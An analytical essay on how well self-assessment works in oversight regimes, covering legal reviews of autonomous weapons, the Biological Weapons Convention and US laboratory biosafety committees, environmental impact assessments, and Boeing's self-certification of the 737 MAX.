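Buchan argues that a modified weapon counts as new, and so needs another review, when the change is material. A state would need another review if it changed software that protects its own computer networks so that the software could pursue attackers into their networks, but not if it made a drone lighter to save fuel. On this view, states need not review AI weapons continuously. Australia has taken a broader approach and plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to cover the whole period from inception through service. Britain has promised in its published policy to review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

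Governments decide for themselves which changes to a weapon are material enough to require a new review. If engineers retrain a drone's target-recognition software, the drone will look the same but may attack different targets. A ministry in a hurry could call this routine maintenance and skip the review. A weapon that learns in the field creates a further problem, because its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update.

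Diplomats tried to address both problems in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The December 2025 version called for a new check when a modification significantly affected how a weapon chose or attacked targets. It also asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly alter its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. That limit may be easier to check than every possible change in behaviour.

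Networks make it harder to decide what to review. One sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. Ten sensors, ten analysis programs and ten launchers give 1,000 possible combinations. The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could extend Article 36 to equipment that is not itself a weapon, just because it might feed information into an attack. It is unclear whether the governments intended this.

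### American rules and American lawyers

The United States has an additional procedure for autonomous weapons. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, many such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. Lawyers must review the weapon at both points. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive other parts of the process but not the legal review. The directive also requires further testing after changes to a system, which at least partly addresses the problem of updates.

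These safeguards depend on lawyers being able to say no. Federal law bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent legal advice of the services' Judge Advocates General, but it does not guarantee that those lawyers will keep their jobs. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks.

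Hegseth did not link the removals to weapons reviews, and secrecy would hide most of their effects on those reviews. Still, a lawyer now has more reason to expect consequences for blocking a weapon that the secretary wants. Removing the head of a compliance group is a more direct way to weaken it than the staff reshuffles that Braithwaite warned about.

### What did governments decide in November 2026?

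Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had produced the ban on blinding lasers, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. The expert group had given them a list of possible elements for an agreement, including legal reviews.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged governments to keep the list's requirements on testing, including tests in realistic and variable conditions. Such tests would give reviewers better evidence, but no one outside the state would have to check it. Britain thought the paragraph on legal reviews was valuable mainly because it encouraged states to share their practices voluntarily. Sharing could show whether a state has a sensible procedure, but not whether it followed that procedure for a particular weapon.

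Governments also still disagreed about how strong the duty should be. Under the December 2025 draft, governments "should" conduct reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. By the last day of the experts' talks in September, the text used "must". Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted this only on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

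At the November conference, many governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article critical of both countries. The conference instead asked the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

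The conference therefore created no new duty to review weapons. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review autonomous weapons under Article 36, but Turkey and other states that have not joined the protocol can continue to argue that they have no such obligation.

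## What happened when states and laboratories policed their own biological work?

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans all biological weapons, so reviewers don't have to work out whether one is legal, as military lawyers do with a new missile. But the same microbes and equipment can be used to make vaccines or weapons. The treaty therefore bans states from holding microbes without a peaceful purpose, or in quantities that such a purpose can't explain. Each government enforces the ban on its own territory, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check compliance.

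### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme over the following years. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an agency that officially made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit the facility. They could have complained to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

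The programme came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what the agency did. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and did not believe the explanations they heard. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia let a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson investigate the Sverdlovsk deaths. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site, which pointed to a leak rather than bad meat.

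The Soviet Union had by then been violating the treaty for about 17 years. Better review procedures or more lawyers would not have helped, since its leaders knew they were violating it and meant to hide it. A ban without inspection relies on each government wanting to comply, and gives other governments little means of detecting violations.

The ban may still have restrained other states. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the Convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible but hard to prove. The United States, for example, had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before it signed the ban.

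### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures. The forms now cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, national laws and past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s without revealing its weapons programme.

Participation has grown but is far from complete. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, the latter equal to about 60% of today's 189 parties. Another 101 had arrived by mid-August 2025. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean more disclosure, because Japan has encouraged newcomers to start with only the forms they have information for.

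Nobody systematically checks whether the declarations are true. Guthrie writes that they are widely thought to lack the detail needed to judge compliance, and states can keep theirs from the public. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also points to doubts about the declarations' accuracy and a lack of analysis of them.

Filling in the forms can still be useful to a government, because officials have to find out which laboratories in their country do relevant work, and ministries that rarely discuss the treaty have to talk to each other. This helps a government that wants to comply and lacks information, but does nothing about one that is lying.

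### Why did inspection fail in 2001?

During the 1990s, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, receive visits from inspectors and accept investigations when another state suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets.

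Their doubts about catching cheats had a technical basis. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can weigh and track, but microbes multiply. A small sample can quickly become a large stock, so counting what is in a freezer shows little about how much a laboratory could produce. A weapons plant can also look much like a vaccine plant, and its staff may be able to clean it before inspectors arrive.

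Suppose there is a 10% chance that a site makes weapons, and that a visit to such a site would reveal the weapons work 30% of the time. A visit that finds nothing lowers that chance to only about 7%. A government might reasonably decide that so little reassurance isn't worth exposing its own secrets.

But under the same invented figures, a large programme would be much harder to hide. If a state runs ten weapons sites and inspectors visit each of them once, the chance of exposing at least one is about 97%, assuming the visits are independent. The technical argument against inspections is therefore much stronger for one small laboratory than for a programme the size of Biopreparat. The protocol's inspectors would also have had to choose the right sites, which a state could have left off its declaration.

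### The talks in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of talks spread over four years. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls verification perhaps the treaty's most contentious subject of the past 25 years. In February 2026 delegates agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another working group to discuss verification, but they did not agree on the group's scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the treaty's core prohibitions, while many others wanted it to cover more.

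By August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of their draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because every state has to accept the whole text and may withdraw its earlier agreement if delegates can't agree on the rest. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. On the first day of the August session, some delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks.

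The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on a proposed scientific advisory body but continuing disagreement over export controls on biological materials and technology. The last five days of talks are due to begin on 7 December 2026. If they succeed, governments will start a new discussion of verification, but inspectors will still have no right to enter a laboratory.

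### How American laboratories review themselves

Scientists largely designed the American system of laboratory review. In 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill to have an independent commission regulate the research instead, but scientific organisations rallied to defeat it.

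Any institution that takes NIH money for experiments that alter an organism's DNA must have an institutional biosafety committee, which has to approve most of these experiments. At least two members must have no other tie to the institution. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how this worked at Virginia Tech. A researcher submitted a plan of 50 to 100 pages, and the chair gave it to members with relevant expertise, or to an outside expert if no member had it. The committee then considered whether the researcher had the training, experience and laboratory space to do the work safely.

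NIH can withdraw funding from an institution that breaks the guidelines. But Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit the committees, because it does not see that as a funder's role.

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 committees for the minutes of their meetings, which the guidelines oblige them to provide. Many refused or struggled to find any. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on possible biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. Committees and NIH officials said that many universities had simply misunderstood broadly written rules, according to GMWatch's repost *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005). Missing minutes also don't prove that a committee never met.

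However, surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 support Hammond's general complaint. Many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and many approved some research without involving the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's requirements. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. These problems may have been more common than the surveys show, since committees that barely functioned were probably less likely to reply.

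These surveys are old, but getting minutes was still hard in 2021. Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their minutes, and after six weeks none had sent any. Four eventually sent them, and a fifth institution had them ready after almost five months.

At Virginia Tech, at least, the committee seems to have changed some research after NIH stepped in. In 2007 the agency found that the committee was not working properly and made it re-examine all relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, said researchers had been used to rubber-stamping. As chair, Adelman sometimes had to tell senior scientists that their work fell short, while seeking a permanent post that needed senior colleagues' approval. Adelman thinks committees can work if the chair is committed and the university supports them. This is one participant's account, and it does not include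 a count of the experiments the committee changed or refused.

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has sat on the Rutgers University committee for 20 years, thinks it works well but that the system has a built-in conflict of interest. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replies that a weak programme can cause an institution so much trouble that few would want one. Her argument is strongest when an accident is likely to become public, and an accident at Texas A&M University nearly did not.

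### The Texas A&M infections

In February 2006 a Texas A&M researcher was exposed to a dangerous pathogen during an experiment and fell ill. The law required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates work with the most dangerous agents. The university did not report it until April 2007, a year after the illness was confirmed, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*.

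The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* traces the disclosure to Hammond's group, the Sunshine Project, which had requested the university's documents under a Texas public information law. As with Biopreparat, the disclosure didn't depend on the institution's own reporting.

On 30 June 2007 the CDC ordered the laboratory to stop all work with the regulated agents while it investigated reports of infected workers. In September it published a long list of violations. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the health department's record of the settlement, includes allegations that the university ran restricted experiments without approval and that the official in charge failed to make sure staff fixed problems found in annual inspections. The case ended without a finding of liability.

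Texas A&M paid a $1 million fine. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that the university had first offered $10,000, and that most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000. The university had an $18 million federal grant for this kind of research. Even a $50,000 fine would have been less than 0.3% of the grant, so the usual penalties gave a university little financial reason to report an infection that nobody else knew about.

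The suspension probably hurt Texas A&M more than the fine did. Elsa Murano, the university's new president, said she had proposed the large sum so that the laboratory could resume work sooner, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008).

### Research that others could misuse

Biosafety committees mainly try to prevent accidents. Dual-use research carries the further risk that someone could use the results of well-meant work to cause serious harm. Under a series of policies on such research that the US government issued from 2012, researchers and a review panel at their own university did much of the work of deciding whether a project was covered, weighing its risks against its benefits and planning how to reduce the risks. The university that wanted the grant therefore had a large say in whether its project received extra scrutiny.

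A stricter policy, published in 2024, greatly increased the number of agents and types of experiment that needed review. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the burden. Universities had prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order on biological research requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the order by arguing that earlier policies lacked enforcement, transparency and top-down oversight.

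The order also suspended government-funded research that might make pathogens more dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Because the pause followed a presidential order, the figure is little help in estimating how often a university's own reviewers would have flagged or refused a project.

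The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could seriously harm society and could have at least one of seven listed outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily.

Researchers still make the first judgement. They must state in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition, and an official at their university certifies the application. If the project might meet it, the researcher and a university panel of at least five experts assess its risks and benefits. A single national board then reviews their assessment and advises the funding agency, which decides.

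The policy calls this board an independent third party. It is independent of the universities, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. It must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which could show how many projects are changed or refused. Those figures have been hard to find.

Researchers who admit that a project might be dangerous face more paperwork, a board review that should take up to 90 days and perhaps a refusal, while those who wrongly deny it may escape notice. The board may audit a random sample of these denials each year, but only up to 25% of them. Funding agencies must also look for risky projects that universities have missed, but they rely heavily on what applicants tell them.

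The penalties are much larger than the old fines. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current funding and up to five years of future federal life sciences grants. For a laboratory that receives $1 million a year, a five-year ban would cost $5 million. Even with a 25% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1.25 million, which should deter many deliberate lies.

Honest disagreement is harder to deal with. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy could be too loose and too strict at the same time if cautious researchers abandon safe projects while confident ones decide that the definition doesn't apply to them.

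The government gave its agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the board and until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. The suspensions from 2025 stay in force until both are in place.

NIH is revising the rules for biosafety committees too. A draft policy from NIH (2026), open for comment until 19 October, would extend the committees' work from altered genes to all biohazards, including natural pathogens that infect people. NIH also asked for comments on standard templates for reporting incidents and recording minutes. Outsiders could more easily compare what committees discussed if the minutes followed a common template and universities released them.

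## Do environmental assessments change projects when the developer writes them?

Developers often change something about a project during an environmental impact assessment, but most of the changes are small and refusals are rare. Researchers can say this with some confidence because many assessments are public, unlike most weapons reviews. The procedure began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed in 1970. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) reported that more than 100 countries had adopted the procedure.

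### Who holds the pen?

An assessment usually has seven steps. The table applies them to a company that wants to open a copper mine.

| Step | Question | Who usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Does the mine need an assessment at all? | The permitting authority, though in Australia the company judges first |
| Scoping | Which effects will the study cover, how far from the mine and for how many years? | The company, sometimes after consulting the authority |
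| Prediction | How much will the mine pollute the river? | The company's consultants |
| Significance | Is that pollution serious enough to matter? | The company's consultants |
| Mitigation | What could reduce the damage? | The company, though the authority can impose conditions |
| Decision | May the company open the mine? | The permitting authority |
| Follow-up | Did the predictions come true, and did the safeguards work? | Usually the company, which reports to the authority |

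In the United States, the federal agency that approves or funds a project is responsible for its environmental study. That agency may itself want the project. Since 2023 Congress has also let a private sponsor write the study under the agency's supervision, as long as the agency evaluates it independently.

The company therefore controls the assessment until officials make their decision, and by then it has largely determined what they know. Its early choices can also determine later judgments. If a mine will leak acid for a century but the study period ends four years after closure, the consultants who judge whether the impacts are significant never consider most of the damage.

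### The study of seven countries

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined 68 of the reports that developers and agencies produce. About ten recent reports came from each of British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The projects and the number of possible impacts in each report varied greatly. But the median report found only two significant impacts from the project itself and no significant cumulative impacts, which build up when several projects affect the same place.

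One innocent explanation is that the process discourages harmful projects before anyone writes the report, so only fairly harmless ones remain. Another explanation is that the methods are biased against finding significant harm.

Thirteen of the reports help separate these explanations because their writers judged significance both before and after mitigation. They listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed a remedy, then reclassified 425 of those impacts (95%) as insignificant on the assumption that the remedies were in place. These projects were not harmless as first designed, so the low final count of significant impacts depends on whether the remedies work.

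The reports gave little reason to believe that the proposed remedies would work. Singh and colleagues found no report that assessed both how well the remedies would work and how uncertain that estimate was. For example, developers proposed to create new fish habitat to replace what they destroyed, but did not discuss research in which such replacements had failed. Some promises were also too vague to enforce. In a typical report, between 5% and 11% of the measures included wording such as "where feasible".

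The mining reports had the clearest gap. Water running through exposed rock can become acidic and pollute rivers for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Of nine reports on mines with this risk, only one covered a long enough period to match the published research. Most covered no more than four years after closure.

Every report relied on professional judgement for most or all of its decisions about significance, and 69% did not clearly explain their criteria. Such judgement is often unavoidable, but the experts usually work for the developer and may want its next contract. Researchers have also studied this conflict of interest among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

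Singh and colleagues didn't visit the sites, so they can't show how many of the 425 impacts remained serious. Permitting authorities often demand more detailed safeguards after receiving the report. The study is strong evidence that developers assume their safeguards will work without showing that they will, but weaker evidence that the safeguards fail.

### Did the predictions come true?

In *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?* (1991), Ralf Buckley compared predictions from Australian environmental assessments with measurements taken after construction, using only predictions specific enough to test with numbers. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be a perfect match. It was 33% when the damage was worse than predicted and 53% when it was as predicted or milder.

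Part of that difference comes from the grouping, because the second group includes predictions that were exactly right, which raises its average. An honest forecaster with poor data could produce the same pattern as an optimistic developer.

In *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (1987), Paul Culhane audited 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that a wide range of outcomes would have fitted them. A forecast that a mine will have "some effect" on fish can hardly be wrong, but it does almost nothing to help an official decide whether to allow the mine.

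Both audits are old, and they could test only predictions about effects that someone had measured. A company that expects bad results has a reason to measure less, so the untested predictions may be less accurate than the tested ones.

### How much do projects change?

Even a poor forecast can improve a project if it makes engineers look at a problem while they can still move a road or redesign a drain. Cashmore and colleagues gathered about a dozen studies of such changes, mostly European. In Britain, developers modified roughly half to two-thirds of the projects studied. In a Dutch study of 100 projects, assessment affected the design of 52.

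Most of these changes were what Cashmore and colleagues call fine tuning. In one small British study, 47% of projects had minor changes and 11% had major ones. Assessments rarely led a developer to choose a different site.

Permit decisions changed even less. British planning officers told researchers they thought the decision would have been reversed without an assessment in only one case, or 3%. In 47% of cases, they thought the assessment had made no difference. In the other half, they thought it had helped without changing the decision, for instance by giving officials material for permit conditions. Those conditions can matter a great deal, since they may limit when a company blasts rock or how much water it takes.

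These figures depend on whom researchers ask and what they count. A Dutch team used three methods to study whether ten assessments had influenced permits. It found an influence in 20% of cases when it relied on official documents, 40% when it reconstructed how officials had reached each decision, and 60% when it asked the participants. Much of the influence may happen in conversations that leave no record. But participants may also like to think that their work mattered, and British officials who said an assessment had influenced them did not always mention it in their summary reports.

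The best evidence that self-assessment itself changes projects is early redesign. In a study of 40 British decisions, 31% of the projects changed only before the developer published its report, when the public had not yet commented on it and no court had examined it. But developers knew that both could happen, so even these changes may partly reflect outside pressure.

Developers may also drop a damaging project before they file anything. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that a good assessment system deters such proposals, but say that the effect would be extremely hard to measure. As with weapons reviews, counting refusals can't measure this deterrent effect. When Singh and colleagues collected their data, authorities had approved 78% of the 68 projects, were still considering 18% and had rejected 4%, or about three.

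### When developers decide whether to apply

Australia's main environmental law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act, requires federal approval for any action likely to have a significant impact on a protected matter, such as a threatened species. Anyone planning to clear land must judge whether the clearing is likely to have such an impact. If they conclude that it is, they refer the plan to the federal government, which decides whether it needs a full assessment. A farmer who concludes the impact will be minor can go ahead without telling the federal government.

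*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) compared satellite data on forests and woodlands with maps of where 1,638 protected species and ecological communities might live. It found that landholders and companies cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of this potential habitat between 2000 and 2017, and that over 93% of the clearing was never referred for environmental assessment.

Some of that 93% of the clearing may have been legal, because a threatened species may not live everywhere that suits it, some clearings were probably too small to matter, and the law exempts some land uses that began before July 2000. The University of Queensland's *Threatened species habitat destruction shows federal laws are broken* (2019) lists several conservation groups among the study's partners, including WWF and The Wilderness Society. Their involvement is a reason to check how the team defined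 habitat, but a major advantage of the satellite record is that it doesn't come from developers.

Even if every landholder had judged honestly, the law could still have missed a large loss, because if thousands of farmers each clear a small part of a habitat, each can reasonably call the effect insignificant. Koalas lost about a million hectares of potential habitat, or 2.3% of the total.

Farming accounts for most of the gap in the two states with the heaviest recent clearing. WWF-Australia (2020) found that farmers in Queensland and New South Wales cleared about 1.04 million hectares of known or likely threatened-species habitat without a referral between 2004 and 2017. They cleared 1,499 hectares with a referral, or about one hectare in 700.

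Government screening also had problems. Natalya Maitz and colleagues studied projects that developers in the same two states referred between 2000 and 2015. The Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024) reports that about half of the threatened-species habitat lost to these projects, 8,176 hectares, was lost to projects the government had judged unlikely to have a significant impact. That implies a total of roughly 16,000 hectares. The area cleared without referral was dozens of times larger, although WWF's figure covers different years and uses different methods. Better decisions on referred projects would therefore have affected only a small share of the clearing.

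### What the Australian reforms change

Some landholders may not have known the rules. *EPBC Roadshow* (Nason, 2026) reports that Cormac Farrell, an official at the new federal regulator, the National Environmental Protection Agency (National EPA), told farmers that many had misunderstood the exemption for existing land uses. Some had expanded into uncleared land or switched from grazing to crops, neither of which was ever exempt. State rules add to the confusion, because Queensland's approval to clear land does not count as federal approval.

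EDO's *Update on EPBC Act reforms* (2026), a guide by an environmental law group, puts more blame on "extremely lax" oversight. The two explanations can both be true, since farmers are less likely to learn a rule that nobody enforces.

Since December 2025 landholders can no longer use the exemption to clear vegetation that has stood for 15 years or more, unless it is part of a forestry operation. They also cannot use it within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line that feeds the Great Barrier Reef. Officials can check compliance with both limits using maps and satellite images, which is much easier than judging whether a farmer's opinion about significance was reasonable.

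But losing the exemption only means that the landholder must consider whether the impact is significant. National EPA's *Agriculture and the EPBC Act* (2026), a guide for farmers, sorts common activities by risk. It says farmers can go ahead with low-risk work such as maintaining existing fences. In uncertain cases, it advises them to write a self-assessment and keep their evidence. For high-risk clearing, the agency recommends a referral, though Farrell expects most people won't need a referral. A written self-assessment at least gives an inspector something to compare with the cleared land.

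The government has also strengthened enforcement. The regulator can now order urgent halts of up to 14 days, extend them once, and use wider audit powers. The maximum penalty for some large companies has risen to A$825 million, according to *Federal environmental reform*, a summary by the law firm Allens. New national standards for projects were due to take effect by 1 December 2026, but they apply when the government assesses a project, so they don't affect clearing that nobody refers for assessment.

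Actual payments may fall far below that maximum. In February 2026, the mining company Alcoa agreed to pay A$55 million for clearing nearly 2,100 hectares of Western Australian forest since 2019 without seeking federal approval, as Chen reports in *Alcoa to pay $39 million after illegally clearing Australian native forest*. That is about A$26,000 a hectare. The Biodiversity Council's *Federal Govt rewards years of illegal jarrah forest clearing by Alcoa* puts the sum at less than 0.5% of the company's 2025 revenue. Alcoa maintains that it followed the law, and the government has allowed it to keep clearing limited areas for 18 months while officials assess its future mining.

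Alcoa was also easy to find because it had a large mine in a forest many people care about. A remote farm attracts less attention. Community groups can ask a federal court to stop unlawful clearing, but EDO warns that such cases are expensive and hard to prove.

### What public comment adds

In the early 1980s the US Forest Service studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State's Methow Valley, where the state's largest migratory deer herd spends the winter. It estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%. The state's game department read the draft study and replied that the loss could exceed 50%.

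The Forest Service summarised the state's view in its final study, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Officials and the public could see that another agency expected more than three times the damage. A self-assessment without public comment might have shown only the lower figure. The Forest Service still approved a resort with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option considered, and told its staff to work on limiting the harm.

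Nobody found out which estimate was better. According to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington's history, the project stalled for financial and logistical reasons and ended in 1995.

Public comment can also be little more than a formality. Singh and colleagues found that developers had consulted business groups in 88% of their sample, environmental groups in 70% and community organisations in 51%. Some groups may have chosen not to take part. But most often, developers recorded local people's concerns or answered them at a meeting, and gave those people no further chance to affect the design or the judgement of significance.

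New Zealand was the exception. In five of its seven reports, Maori teams identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the damage to them. Writing part of the review gave the people who would bear the harm far more influence than commenting on a finished draft would have.

### What courts add

NEPA requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major actions and to consider alternatives, but not to choose the least harmful one. Opponents of the Methow resort tested this limit in court. An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to develop measures to protect the deer and the valley's air before it granted a permit. It also required a worst-case analysis if the agency could not get adequate information.

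The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. According to ELR's summary of the decision, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), an agency needs neither a final, detailed mitigation plan nor a worst-case analysis. Under this reading, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved a resort that halved the herd if it had properly considered and disclosed the danger.

The law nevertheless had force because opponents could sue over a bad study. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court found that the Atomic Energy Commission had not taken its new duty seriously and made it rewrite its rules. Courts could also cancel an approval until the agency fixed its study, and a delay of a year or two can cost a developer a lot. Lawsuits therefore made poor reviews more likely to be exposed and more damaging to those who wrote them. They also gave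 agencies a reason to write very long studies that would survive in court, whether or not the extra pages improved the project.

The Uinta Basin Railway, a proposed line to carry oil out of Utah, shows how powerful these lawsuits can be and how that power has recently declined. Opponents persuaded an appeals court to cancel the railway's federal approval in 2023. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, ruling that the agency did not have to study the oil drilling that the railway would serve or the refining at the other end (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*). All eight justices who took part agreed on the outcome.

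The ruling applies well beyond railways. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, judges must now defer heavily to an agency's choices about what to study, and they need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects a violation. Opponents are therefore less likely to win, and a win may do less to hold up the project. There is a reasonable case for the change, since the railway's regulator does not control oil wells or refineries and a study of every indirect effect could take years. But an oil railway's indirect effects may well be its largest.

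The Trump administration weakened the procedure further. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew the NEPA regulations it had issued for the whole government since 1978. Many agencies then replaced their own procedures, and several of them made it optional to publish a draft study for comment. Under such a procedure, Washington's game officials might not have seen the ski resort study in time to add their estimate of the deer losses.

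## Do manufacturers understate the dangers of their own products?

A mining company writes its own environmental study, but officials decide whether the mine opens. Aircraft makers, food companies and banks sometimes make part of the approval decision themselves. The clearest evidence of bias comes from German banks, which systematically understated the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. Nobody can measure the errors in aircraft or food companies' self-assessments as precisely, but investigators have shown in detail how a self-assessment can miss a fatal danger.

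### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before American airlines can fly it. US law lets the agency delegate some of this work. A unit of Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, checks the company's designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf. Delegation was meant to let these employees handle well-understood, low-risk designs while FAA engineers concentrated on new or safety-critical ones.

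The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed that the plane was pointing too steeply into the airflow. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, and 346 people on board died.

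A manufacturer classes each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and more serious classes require stronger safeguards. Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control of the plane or add to the crew's workload. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that a higher class would have required MCAS to use at least two sensors.

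The classification depended on how pilots would react. The table compares Boeing's assumptions and tests with the accident flights, as described in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency.

| Boeing's safety assessment | The accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail | Several alerts went off at once, and neither crew immediately began the right procedure |
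| Simulator pilots felt the nose drop and saw a control wheel turn | Pilots also had a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude |
| Pilots would correct the plane's trim and remove the force on the controls | MCAS could activate again five seconds after a correction, and did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight |

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the faulty sensor that would cause it, so the pilots never faced the other alerts the sensor would trigger. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance and it used them for all its models, so it was not simply ignoring the rules.

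But Boeing also had evidence that the assumptions could be wrong. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), at least four authorized representatives knew about the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, which the rules did not require them to do.

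Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look routine. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

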